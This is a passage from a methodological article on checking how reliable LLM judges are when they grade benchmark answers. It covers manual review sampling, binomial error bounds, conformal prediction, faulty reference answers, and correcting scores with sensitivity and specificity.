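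The reasons judges give with their verdicts don't help much either. The four judges Shergadwala tested repeated more than 99% of their verdicts, but their reasons were much less consistent. Each judge checked 320 workplace texts against lists of requirements 90 times, and Shergadwala grouped the explanations for each verdict by the evidence they cited. The largest group held 99% of the explanations when a text had to contain a certain phrase, but only 19% when it had to stay within 200 words.

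A judge might count 185 words on one run and 192 on the next, and at most one of these counts can be right. A judge whose count varies by seven words is not applying a limit of exactly 200, even if it cites that limit in its explanation. For questions of tone and style, the share in the largest group ranged from 35% to 83%, but a low share is less worrying there because a text can contain several motivating words, and a judge that cites a different one each time may be right every time.

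Rhodes tested whether models can tell which rules need a judge. Code can check that a company keeps its logs for 24 months, but not that a disclosure is "adequate". The four models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases like these. They did worse on 73 conditions from the rules of a working credit agent, where all four tended to answer that code would be enough. Of the 24 conditions that needed judgement, GPT-4o misclassified 17, Claude Sonnet 15, Llama 3.1 11 and Claude Opus 7.

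One of the rules forbids the agent from recording a customer's consent unless the customer has explicitly given it. Reading the consent field isn't enough to check this, because the agent fills in that field itself.

With only 24 conditions, the 95% intervals are about 35 percentage points wide. The labels are also open to dispute, because the rule set assigned 20 of the 24 to both code and judgement. If those 20 count as checkable, only four conditions remain, of which GPT-4o got three wrong and Claude Opus one. GPT-4o made the opposite mistake on financial and AI regulations, where it sent 74% of the checkable conditions to a judge. The study is a good reason not to let a model decide alone which grading rules to turn into code, but its error rates probably would not apply to a benchmark.

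Rhodes also tried more detailed instructions, with a decision procedure and eight worked examples. The share of conditions from the EU AI Act on which the models disagreed fell from 65% to 34%. But where the models newly agreed on a regulation, they matched another language model's reference labels only 57.7% of the time. With eight different but equally correct examples, the figure was 75.9%. Worked examples in a judge's prompt may similarly move the boundary in ways their author didn't intend.

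### People can't state their boundary either

A person who grades answers can't list everything they would accept. Rhodes compares the problem to the legal distinction between rules and standards. A speed limit is a rule because its content is fixed before anyone drives, while "drive with reasonable care" is a standard, which courts interpret case by case. Even with written guidelines, human graders disagree about borderline answers, as they did in the study by Thakur and colleagues. If graders had to state the exact boundary first, nobody could grade free-form answers.

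Human graders have some advantages over judges. If a grader rejects "December" because the question asked for a date, colleagues can dispute the reason, record it as a ruling and expect the grader to follow it next time. A judge can write the same reason, but Shergadwala's results suggest that a judge's stated reasons predict its later decisions poorly. A person can also notice that the rules don't cover a case and ask someone, even if there is no special label for such cases.

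A person's grading is also uncertain mainly when an answer is nearly right. Some judges in *Checking the Checkers* accepted a meaningless symbol as an answer, which no human grader would do. The best answer to the objection seems to be that people can usually guess roughly where another person's vague boundary lies, while a model judge may accept answers that nobody would think to test.

People don't provide a proof or a complete list of what they will accept either. Their judgements aren't perfectly repeatable, and their explanations can be rationalisations. Agreement between people also doesn't show that they are right. Rhodes cites psychiatry, where more specific diagnostic criteria made doctors agree more often without making the diagnoses more valid. It is also unknown whether people agree with each other more than models do about which rules need judgement. Rhodes had human labels for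 53 financial rules, but they all came from one person.

### Moving part of the verdict into code

Giving a judge less to decide reduces the part of the grading that nobody can describe. For the physics question, a model could copy the final number out of the response, and code could then apply the 1% rule. Once the number is known, the accepted values are again those from 9.7119 to 9.9081.

The model can still copy the wrong number. If a response reads "Most people would say 10, but the value here is 9.79", the code will accept 9.79 and reject 10. The code can check that the copied number occurs in the response, but that wouldn't catch this mistake because both numbers do.

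*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) extends this idea to larger systems. Wherever a model's output becomes structured data, such as a number in a named field, a computer-checked proof can cover the calculations that follow. The proof guarantees that the result follows from the data, but not that the model read the text correctly.

A set of partial checks can also leave something out. One obligation that Rhodes tested had three clauses, but the check a model wrote for it covered only one. A person should therefore compare the finished checks with the original grading rule. For a benchmark this is a small job, because the designers write the rules once and in advance.

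### Proof checkers for mathematics

Mathematical proofs allow a much stronger guarantee. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, a small program called the kernel checks every step. If the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from Lean's axioms, no matter who or what wrote the proof. Lean's rules define exactly which proofs the kernel accepts, even though there are infinitely many.

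The checker needs careful use because Lean lets a writer put the word "sorry" in place of a missing proof, or add new axioms. Koomullil therefore counts a certificate as valid only if it has no such gaps and relies on no axioms beyond three standard ones.

Miranda (2026), in *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof*, points out that the kernel doesn't check whether the theorem is the one somebody meant to prove. For example, a theorem about "every natural number smaller than 0" is true regardless of how it continues, because there are no such numbers. Lean would accept a valid proof of it, even if the original question was about numbers greater than 0. A person or a judge still has to compare the formal statement with the question. The statement is usually much shorter than the proof, so there is less to get wrong, but nobody can say exactly which statements a judge would accept as faithful.

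Miranda concludes that benchmarks that grade proofs in ordinary language measure the wrong thing. This is persuasive if the aim is to find out whether a theorem is true, but less so if the aim is to test how well a model argues. A Lean proof doesn't show that the model's written proof of the same theorem is sound, because the written proof may skip a step that the Lean proof includes.

### Statistical guarantees

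Conformal prediction is a statistical method that identifies doubtful verdicts in a way that limits how often the rest are wrong. It does not try to describe the boundary. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi list conformal methods among the existing guarantees for large language models.

In its simplest form, people first label a random sample of *n* answers. For each one, the researcher calculates a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the judge gave to the human label. A high score means that the judge found the right label unlikely. To be right at least 95% of the time, the researcher sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position

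$$k = \lceil 0.95\,(n+1) \rceil$$

as a cut-off. For each new answer, the method keeps every label whose score is no higher than the cut-off. The result can be "correct", "incorrect" or both.

With 199 labelled answers, *k* is 190. Suppose the 190th score is 0.62, so the method keeps any label with a probability of at least 38%. If the judge gives A (correct) a probability of 99% for "23 October 2018", the method keeps only that label. If the judge gives A 53% and B 47% for "October 2018", the method keeps both, and a person should decide.

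The labels kept are guaranteed to include the human label at least 95% of the time, provided the new answer comes from the same source as the labelled ones. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking, and 190 of those are at or below the cut-off. This holds however bad the judge is, but a judge that is often confidently wrong produces a very high cut-off, so most answers keep both labels and the method saves little work. Judges that reason before answering tend to have this problem, because the probability of the final token is usually close to 1. For these judges, the share of repeated runs that returned each label may work better as a score.

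The 95% is an average over possible samples and over types of answer. With one particular sample of 199 answers, the true rate will usually be between 92% and 98%. A judge could also do perfectly on dates and badly on formulas and still average 95%. Setting a separate cut-off for each type fixes this, but requires a labelled sample of each. The guarantee covers only agreement with the human labels, including any that are wrong.

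Wadhwa and colleagues combine their exact bounds with a different statistical guarantee. They drew 300 prompts at random from a large collection of attempts to extract private email addresses. For each of their five models, they concluded with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the prompts in the collection had more than a 10% chance of producing a leaked address. Someone testing a judge could sample from a collection of wrong answers in the same way and put an upper bound on the share the judge accepts, much as a manual review does.

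Both guarantees assume that new cases resemble the sample. For a judge, this assumption fails if somebody changes the grading rules, the judge's version or the kind of question. It can also fail when somebody adds a new model to the benchmark, because that model's answers may differ from those in the labelled sample. The failure is most serious when developers use the judge to train a model, because the wrong answers that the judge accepts then become more common than they were in the sample.

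## Checking verdicts with a small manual review

Two people can estimate in a few hours how often a judge is wrong on a particular benchmark by grading a random sample of the answers themselves and comparing their grades with the judge's verdicts. Unlike invented test cases, a random sample shows how common the judge's mistakes are among the answers that models actually give.

### The procedure

1. Divide the verdicts into accepted and rejected, and draw a random sample from each, for example 50 and 50. If the judge accepted only 5% of the answers, a plain random sample of 100 would contain about five accepted ones, which is too few to estimate the rate of false accepts. If it accepted fewer than 50 answers in total, review all of them.
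2. Shuffle the two samples together. Remove the judge's verdict, its explanation and the name of the model that wrote the answer.
3. Have two people grade every answer separately, with the same grading rules and reference answers that the judge had. Let them mark an answer as unclear and flag a reference that looks wrong.
4. Calculate how often the two people agree before they discuss any answers. Then have them settle their differences, and ask a third person if they can't.
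5. Compare the settled grades with the judge's verdicts, and record the cause of each mismatch.
6. Fix what can be fixed and regrade all the answers. The old error rate no longer applies after that, so draw a new sample if the fix changed many verdicts.

Graders in Chandak and colleagues' study spent more than a minute on each answer, so 100 answers would take each person about two hours. On easy material, one person per answer may be enough. Thakur and colleagues had three people grade the same 1,200 trivia answers, found almost no disagreement, and then used one grader per answer.

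Most mismatches have one of four causes:

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | It rejects a correct list because the order differs. | change the prompt or the judge |
| Reference | The reference gives the wrong year. | correct it and regrade every model's answer |
| Rules | No rule says whether "October 2018" is complete enough. | write a rule and log the ruling |
| Question | "How far is it?" doesn't say which unit to use. | reword the question or drop it |

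*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a similar system, in which a settled disagreement leads to a corrected human label, a revised guideline or a better judge. The system also checks the reviewers by mixing answers with known grades into their work without telling them.

Totals can be misleading about the cause of a judge's errors. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), an automated judge passed 45 proofs that a person had failed. The person had given 32 of them 4 or 5 points out of 7, but the judge could only give 0, 1, 6 or 7. If the judge rated a proof as mostly right but with a gap, it had to round the score to 1 or 6, and 6 was a pass. The scale caused this problem, so a better model would have had it too.

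Two judges can also have similar error rates but make different mistakes. *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian benchmark of how well models remember facts about a user, sorted the errors of two judges by hand. One made 77 errors on 1,543 questions and the other made 96. The first marked two wrong answers as correct, and the second marked 21. Another 30 of the second judge's errors were wrong answers that it labeled incomplete, which doesn't change the score if wrong and incomplete answers both count as incorrect.

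### What 50 or 100 verdicts can establish

If a judge's true error rate is *e*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* random verdicts is $(1-e)^n$. The upper 95% bound, which the rule of three approximates, is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$e = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a manual review finds no errors in a random sample of 50 verdicts, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the judge's error rate is 5.8%. For 100 verdicts, it is 3.0%. An error-free sample of 50 therefore can't distinguish a nearly perfect judge from one that gets one verdict in 20 wrong.

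If the reviewers find errors, the exact binomial method gives a range of plausible error rates. With five errors in 100, the lower limit is the rate at which five or more errors would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is the rate at which five or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time.

| Errors found | Observed rate | 95% bound or interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 0% | up to 5.8% |
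| 0 of 100 | 0% | up to 3.0% |
| 1 of 50 | 2% | 0.1% to 10.6% |
| 5 of 50 | 10% | 3.3% to 21.8% |
| 5 of 100 | 5% | 1.6% to 11.3% |
| 10 of 200 | 5% | 2.4% to 9.0% |
| 20 of 400 | 5% | 3.1% to 7.6% |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many reviews. For most projects, reviewing 100 verdicts is enough to find out whether the judge has a serious problem, but not to show that a judge with a 4% error rate is better than one with 6%.

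These figures are accurate only if the verdicts are independent. If the sample contains five models' answers to the same question, one faulty reference answer can cause five errors, so the true uncertainty is larger than the table shows.

### A worked tally

Suppose a judge accepts 300 of 1,000 answers and rejects the other 700. Reviewers grade 50 answers from each group and find five false accepts and one false reject.

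| Judge's verdict | Total | Reviewed | Errors found | Error rate | 95% interval | Estimated errors in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 300 | 50 | 5 false accepts | 10% | 3.3% to 21.8% | 30 |
| Incorrect | 700 | 50 | 1 false reject | 2% | 0.1% to 10.6% | 14 |
| **All** | **1,000** | **100** | **6** | **4.4%** | **roughly 1% to 8%** | **44** |

The overall error rate is 4.4% rather than 6%, although the reviewers found six errors in 100 verdicts. Accepted answers made up half the sample but only 30% of the benchmark, so each group needs to count in proportion to its real size:

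$$0.3 \times 10\% + 0.7 \times 2\% = 4.4\%$$

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) use the same weighting in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* to estimate a model's accuracy from a partial review. They grouped answers by the model's stated confidence, which produced groups of very unequal size. With 200 reviews, the typical error of the estimate was 4.56 percentage points when they reviewed equal numbers from each group, compared with 2.46 when they reviewed in proportion to group size.

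An equal split works well in the tally because errors are more common in the smaller group. With these error rates, reviewing 48 accepted and 52 rejected answers would give the most precise overall estimate. The equal split also gives a usable error rate for each group, which a researcher needs to correct the judge's score of 30%.

### Why suspicious cases give no error rate

Reviewers can find wrong verdicts faster by reading the answers most likely to be misjudged, such as those whose verdicts changed between runs. But the error rate among these answers is a poor estimate of the error rate among the rest.

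In *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026), two people graded a shuffled set of 125 items that combined a random sample of 100 with cases the researchers had picked, including some the automated grader had left unresolved. The settled human grades differed from the automated ones in 7 of 99 clear comparisons (7%) on the random sample and 7 of 21 (33%) on the picked cases. Pooling the two would give 12%, a figure that depends mostly on how many difficult cases the researchers chose to add.

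Choi and colleagues show how little a review proves if the selection isn't random. In the tally above, 94 of the 100 reviewed verdicts are right and six are wrong. The other 900 could all be right or all be wrong, so the overall error rate could be anything from 0.6% to 90.6%. Random selection narrows this to roughly 1% to 8%, because it makes a very unrepresentative sample unlikely.

A project with enough time should review two separate samples of verdicts, a random one to estimate the error rate and a targeted one to find faults.

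### How published studies do it

Several recent papers review between 200 and 400 verdicts. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two people graded 400 short answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample had 20 answers the judge had accepted and 20 it had rejected for each combination of five datasets and two models. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), two of the researchers graded 235 randomly chosen answers.

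*BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark of questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, had two people apply 200 marking criteria to models' answers. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026), which introduces a system for analysing brain scans, checked a random 20% of its judges' verdicts by hand. The table gives Cohen's kappa.

| Study | Sample | Between the two people | Judge and each person |
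|---|---|---|---|
| *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* | 400 answers | 0.95 | 0.97 and 0.93 |
| *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* | 235 answers | 0.92 | 0.81 and 0.73 |
| *BLUEX v2* | 200 criteria | 0.82 | 0.69 and 0.64 |
| *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* | 272 verdicts | – | 0.94 |

The first study has the best design, and its judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. But its kappa applies to a sample with equal numbers of accepted and rejected answers. With the error rates from the tally above, kappa would be 0.88 in such a sample and 0.78 on a hard benchmark where the judge accepted only 5% of the answers.

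The second study reports an average kappa of 0.82 and calls it "almost perfect agreement", but that average includes the agreement between the two people. The judge's average kappa with them was 0.77, and the judge disagreed with one of them on 14% of the answers.

In BLUEX v2, most of the judge's errors were false accepts, which the paper describes as preferable to false rejects in a benchmark meant for ranking models. This preference is reasonable if the judge is equally lenient with every model. In the study by Thakur and colleagues, even the crude "contains" rule ranked nine models almost exactly as people did. But the scores from their best judges differed from people's by up to five points, so good agreement and a good ranking don't guarantee an accurate score. The 200 criteria in BLUEX v2 came from only 55 answers to 11 questions, so they provide less information than 200 separate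 questions would.

Of the 272 verdicts on the brain-scan system, 245 were about whether sources supported a claim and only 15 involved an answer key. The judge was right on all 15, which puts an upper bound of 18% on its error rate for that kind of question. The reviewers could also see the judge's verdicts while checking them.

Newer judges still need checking. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to grade a chatbot that answers students' questions about university policy. On correctness, scored from 0 to 2, its kappa with people was only 0.14, and its average score was 1.44, compared with 1.24 from people. On another criterion, whether the source text supported the answer, the averages were almost identical (1.67 and 1.63), but kappa was 0.40. Averages can be similar even when there is a lot of disagreement about individual answers. A three-level score for policy advice is harder to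 agree on than whether two dates match, so kappa would probably be higher for answer matching.

Much larger reviews exist, mainly for comparing judges. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) had three experts grade each of 1,994 answers and tested 54 judges against those grades.

### Checking a judge with other models

*Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (Spörer, 2026) tested 20 models on 2,967 questions about companies' annual reports. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the answers from 16 of the models, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged those from the remaining four. Other models did part of the checking by regrading a sample of 100 answers. They agreed with the original verdicts 89% to 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.78 to 0.88.

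These figures are about as high as those in some of the human reviews, but they are weaker evidence that the verdicts are right. Model judges share many of their mistakes, so two of them can agree on a wrong verdict. The figures also don't show which model was right in the 6% to 11% of cases where the models differed. The check is reasonable evidence for Spörer's narrower claim that the scores don't depend on which version of Claude did the grading.

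When the judge and a person disagree about a proof, somebody has to read it, because a stronger model doesn't settle the disagreement either. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* had GPT-5.5 regrade 40 proofs on which its judge and a person had disagreed, without showing it either grade. GPT-5.5 agreed with the judge on 18 proofs and with the person on 22. The paper points out that a model's disagreement with a person doesn't make the human grade doubtful.

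Other models are still useful for finding answers that people should read. Spörer's project also had people check answers, but only rejected ones, and they found mistakes in the references.

### When the reference is wrong

Before the main run, Spörer's team generated answers with some of the models and read every one that the judge rejected. This led them to revise 67 reference answers that were incomplete and 15 that contained claims the annual report didn't support.

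Wrong reference answers cause a larger share of rejections as models improve. Suppose 3% of the references on a 1,000-question benchmark are wrong. A model that answers half the questions correctly will have about 515 answers rejected, and only 15 of these will be correct answers that conflict with a wrong reference. A model that answers 98% correctly will have about 49 rejected, and more than half of these, about 29, will be correct.

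Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found a real case of this in *TheoPhysEval*. They collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics from leading experts and graded the answers by comparing numbers, without a judge. At first they thought GPT-6 Astra had got several problems wrong, but when they consulted the experts who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. After the experts corrected the errors, the model's answers matched on all of these problems, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

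Two reviewers who compared these answers with the references would have agreed completely and rejected them all, as would a perfect judge. Finding such an error requires checking the reference itself, by working the problem again or looking up the fact in an independent source. On a benchmark that strong models have nearly solved, this check is worth doing for every answer from the best model that was marked wrong.

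That check can only raise scores, because it leaves out wrong answers that match a wrong reference. Such matches should be rare in TheoPhysEval, where the answers are numbers that are hard to guess. But some of the experts used AI tools to solve their own problems, so a model and a reference could share a mistake. Checking the references for a few random accepted answers would help find such mistakes.

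Chandra and colleagues also found two questions that didn't fully specify which conventions to use, so more than one number could be right. They changed the grading key to allow the conventions the models had chosen. A model tested by another research group might choose a different convention, and the key would then need another change.

A model can help find faulty questions. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) tested this by giving OpenAI's o1 the first 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, along with the official answers and several models' responses. o1 was right about 98% of the questions it flagged as invalid, so experts wasted little time on false alarms, though this figure doesn't show how many faulty questions it missed.

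### Who should review, and what they should see

Comparing an answer with a reference takes much less expertise than deciding whether the answer is true. In *Beyond Case Law*, two of the researchers, who had no special legal training, graded answers to legal questions using the official answers and the relevant documents. Their agreement reached a kappa of 0.88.

Checking the reference usually takes expertise. Chandra and colleagues believe that no single physicist could attempt more than a fraction of their 50 problems, so they went back to the people who had written the problems. Careful work alone isn't enough either. The annotators in Spörer's project worked full-time for several weeks with instructions to double-check every answer, and human accuracy on the questions was 82.8%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 88.4%, excluding questions for which the search software failed to find the right passage.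 A reviewer who overrules a strong model from memory may well be wrong, so reviewers should cite a source or show a calculation when they reject a reference.

Reviewers who see the judge's verdict first may lean towards it, an effect known as anchoring. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found this effect in crowdworkers who labelled texts with a language model's suggestions on screen. The task was deliberately ambiguous, and it is unclear from the study whether experts would be influenced less. The effect is probably small when an answer is clearly right or wrong, but it matters more for borderline answers, where a fluent explanation from the judge could persuade a tired reviewer.

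Anchoring makes a judge look better than it is, so the 96% agreement in the brain-scan study may be somewhat too high. Hiding the verdict only requires leaving a column out of the spreadsheet. When the reviewers have finished, they can read the judge's explanations for the mismatches, which may point to something they missed. If they change a grade as a result, they should record both the old and new grades.

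### Answers with two defensible verdicts

Some answers stay unclear no matter how carefully people read them. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) studies what happens when reviewers must choose a single label for such answers.

Suppose ten people must mark "October 2018" correct or incorrect, and they split five to five. Five may be sure it is correct and five sure it isn't, or all ten may think either verdict is defensible and have picked one arbitrarily. The recorded labels are the same in both cases. Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can work out from such labels how many people would have accepted both verdicts, unless the instructions specify what to do when both seem reasonable.

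This can lead researchers to pick the wrong judge. Guerdan and colleagues compared eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks, such as toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. On toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with people who had to choose one label, and Mistral Small came seventh. But when judges were measured on whether they would filter out the same texts as people who could select both labels, Mistral Small came first and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did 30% worse.

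The 30% is the most extreme result, and it rests partly on an assumption. Guerdan and colleagues had no data on how often people who chose one label would also have accepted the other, so they simulated a range of probabilities. Toxicity is much more a matter of opinion than whether an answer matches a reference, so the effect on a correctness judge with clear grading rules is probably much smaller.

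Guerdan and colleagues' main recommendation is to give reviewers a third option, "either verdict is defensible", with instructions on when to use it. If reviewers find three clear errors among 50 accepted answers and mark two more as defensible either way, the researcher can report an error rate of 6% to 10%. If many answers get the third verdict, the grading rules need more work. For projects that already have labels made without this option, Guerdan and colleagues found that collecting both kinds of label for only 100 items worked almost as well as having both for every item.

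### Can the judge replace a human grader?

When people often disagree with each other, even a very good judge can't agree with all of them. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) therefore compares the judge with individual people instead of a fixed standard. The test needs at least three people to grade the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen items.

The test leaves out one person at a time. For each item, it counts how many of the remaining people agree with the judge, and how many agree with the person left out. Let $\rho_j^f$ be the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as person *j*, and $\rho_j^h$ the share on which person *j* does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both. The judge beats person *j* if

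$$\rho_j^f > \rho_j^h - \varepsilon$$

by a statistically significant margin. The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the fact that a judge is cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for trained graders and 0.1 for crowdworkers. After a correction for running several tests at once, the judge passes if it beats at least half of the people.

For example, suppose the judge does worse than an expert on 14 of 100 answers, better on 3 and equally well on 83. Then $\rho_j^f$ is 0.86 and $\rho_j^h$ is 0.97. With an allowance of 0.2, the judge has to beat 0.77, so it wins. With an allowance of 0.1, it has to beat 0.87, so it loses. An allowance of 0.2 seems too generous for grading short factual answers, because people agree on nearly all of them and a judge that does worse on 14 in 100 has a real problem. A smaller allowance makes the test stricter but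 requires more items. Calderon and colleagues found that going from 0.2 to 0.1 roughly doubled the number of items needed.

They tried the test with six models on ten datasets, including restaurant reviews, summaries and pictures of skin lesions. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one type of prompt. None of the tasks was answer matching, so the pass rates are little evidence of how well models judge whether answers are correct.

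The original test requires the same people to grade all the items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement, which helps when many people each grade a few answers. It needs at least three human labels per item, which can come from any graders. The test repeatedly draws a random set of items and labels, replaces one human label per item with the judge's, and checks whether agreement falls. By default, the judge passes only if the test shows that disagreement rises by less than 10%.

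This version is much stricter on clear-cut tasks, because the allowance shrinks as people agree more. If people's disagreement is 0.05 on a scale where 1 means agreement no better than chance, the judge can raise it only to 0.055 and still pass. In tests of 18 models on 20 datasets, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or in 95 when each used its best prompt. About 100 items were often enough.

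Both tests treat people's shared opinion as the standard, so they can't reveal a wrong reference. Passing them also doesn't show how often the judge accepts wrong answers or rejects correct ones. For a benchmark with short reference answers, the blind sample of 50 accepted and 50 rejected answers is therefore more useful, and it needs only two people. The replacement tests are more useful for long or open-ended answers, where people often disagree and there may be no reference to check.

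## Correcting and reporting the score

In the tally from the manual review, the model's raw score was 30%, but an estimated 10% of the 300 accepted answers were wrong and 2% of the 700 rejected ones were correct. Taking away the 30 false accepts and adding the 14 false rejects gives the corrected score:

$$\frac{270 + 14}{1{,}000} = 28.4\%$$

The judge got an estimated 44 verdicts wrong, but this makes the raw score only 1.6 points too high because the two kinds of error partly cancel. The 30 false accepts raise the score by 3 points, and the 14 false rejects lower it by 1.4. If all 44 errors had been false accepts, the raw score would have been 4.4 points too high.

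### How precise the corrected score is

The corrected score depends on only 100 reviewed answers, so it has a sampling error of its own. Let *p* be the raw score, *a* the share of accepted answers that are correct and *b* the share of rejected answers that are correct. With 50 reviews in each group, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{p^2\,\frac{a(1-a)}{50} + (1-p)^2\,\frac{b(1-b)}{50}} = \sqrt{0.3^2 \times \frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{50} + 0.7^2 \times \frac{0.02 \times 0.98}{50}} = 0.019$$

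A 95% interval extends about two standard errors, or 3.7 points, each way. This formula understates the uncertainty when the reviewers find only one error in a group. A common fix is to add one imaginary correct answer and one imaginary incorrect answer to each group before calculating the interval, which mainly raises its upper end.

| What the interval allows for | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Raw score: choice of questions only | 27.2% to 32.8% |
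| Corrected score: review, simple formula | 24.7% to 32.1% |
| Corrected score: review, with the imaginary answers | 24.7% to 33.7% |
| Corrected score: review with the imaginary answers, and choice of questions | 24.1% to 34.3% |

The raw score has the narrowest interval only because its calculation assumes that the judge makes no mistakes. The last row is the one to publish if the 1,000 questions represent a larger set that the benchmark could have included.

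In this case the correction is smaller than its standard error, so the review doesn't establish that 30% is too high. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites earlier work in epidemiology showing that a corrected estimate can have a larger average error than the raw one. Correction is more useful when a judge is strongly biased in one direction, like the judge in *Beyond Case Law* that scored a model about ten points too low.

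### Correcting with sensitivity and specificity

The 10% and 2% apply only to the model whose answers the reviewers graded. A stronger model produces fewer wrong answers that the judge could accept and more correct answers that it could reject, so both rates would change even if the judge behaved the same way. Sensitivity and specificity avoid this problem because they separately measure how the judge handles correct and wrong answers.

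Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a formula based on them in 1978, for medical screening tests. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it in a few steps. Let $\theta$ be the true score, *s* the sensitivity and *t* the specificity. The judge accepts a share *s* of the correct answers and a share $1-t$ of the wrong ones, so the raw score is

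$$p = s\,\theta + (1-t)(1-\theta) = (s+t-1)\,\theta + 1 - t$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + t - 1}{s + t - 1}$$

In the tally, the judge accepted 270 of an estimated 284 correct answers, a sensitivity of 95.1%, and rejected 686 of 716 wrong ones, a specificity of 95.8%. The formula returns the same corrected score as before:

$$\frac{0.300 + 0.958 - 1}{0.951 + 0.958 - 1} = \frac{0.258}{0.909} = 28.4\%$$

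These rates have to come from the estimated totals for all 1,000 answers. The reviewers read as many accepted answers as rejected ones, so calculating the rates directly from the 100 reviewed answers would give a sensitivity of 45/46 and a specificity of 49/54. The formula would then give 23.4%.

Now suppose the same judge gives a second model a raw score of 60%. If its sensitivity and specificity are the same for this model, the corrected score is

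$$\frac{0.600 + 0.958 - 1}{0.909} = 61.4\%$$

This time the correction is upwards. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that a judge with sensitivity $s$ and specificity $t$ overstates true scores below $(1-t)/(2-s-t)$ and understates those above it. This threshold is 46% for the judge in the tally and 75% for a lenient judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. Reusing the 10% and 2% from the first model would have moved the second model's score in the wrong direction, to 54.8%.

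The second model's score of 61.4% is less certain than it looks. Most of its answers are correct, so the score depends heavily on how often the judge rejects correct answers, and the reviewers found only one such error. If they had found none, the score would have been 58.3%, and if they had found two, 64.6%. The simple 95% interval, which accounts only for the review's sampling error, runs from about 55% to 68%.

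Low scores have the opposite problem, because they depend mostly on specificity. Edwards and colleagues give a medical example where 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. The correction lowers this to 2.4%. The standard error is 3.7 points, largely because the estimate of specificity came from only 32 people without HIV. The formula can also give an impossible value. If the judge in the tally accepted 3% of a weak model's answers, the corrected score would be −1.3%. This can happen by chance or because the judge's error rates are different for that model.

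Rogan and Gladen's own interval performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*. Lee, Zeng and colleagues use a later version that also adds imaginary answers. In their simulations with the lenient judge above, 1,000 answers to score and 200 human-graded answers, this interval contained the true score about 95% of the time. The usual interval around the raw score almost never did, except at a few values of the true score.

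### When the judge treats two models differently

If a researcher uses the same sensitivity and specificity for every model, the correction can't change the models' ranking. It divides every gap between raw scores by $s+t-1$, so the 30-point gap between the two models becomes 33 points. If the judge favours one model, the corrected scores would still be biased towards it.

If the second model's wrong answers are unusually convincing, the judge's specificity on them might be 85% instead of 95.8%. The corrected score would then be 56.2% instead of 61.4%.

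Fiedler found a much worse case in the biology questions of MMLU-Pro. Two judges decided whether a model's reasoning led to the correct option, without seeing the model's final choice or a reference answer. The table shows Mistral Large's results as a judge. The corrected figures are medians from repeated resampling.

| Method | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 |
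| Raw judge score | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen, with Qwen's error rates for both | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen, with each model's own error rates | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference, with human labels for each model | 80.7% | 65.8% | +14.9 |

The judge accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. The raw scores therefore ranked the wrong model first, and correcting both models' scores with the same error rates made the mistake larger. The 95% interval for the gap after this correction ran from −49 to −19 points, so the wrong conclusion looked well supported. Using each model's own error rates removed most of the bias, but the interval widened to between −64 and +53 points. Prediction-powered inference ranked the right model first but made the gap about three times too large.

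This judge was barely better than guessing on Gemma's answers, where $s+t-1$ was 0.09, compared with 0.91 in the tally. A judge that compares short answers with a reference should usually have a value closer to the tally's, and any mismatch between models would then cause less error.

Fiedler recommends estimating $s+t-1$ for each model and checking whether the difference between models is clearly more than zero. Even if it isn't, a shared correction may not be safe. On the mathematics questions, the difference could have been due to chance, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind Qwen when it was really 0.3 points ahead. The safest approach is a separate review for each model. If that is too much work, the models with close scores should be reviewed first.

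### Prediction-powered inference

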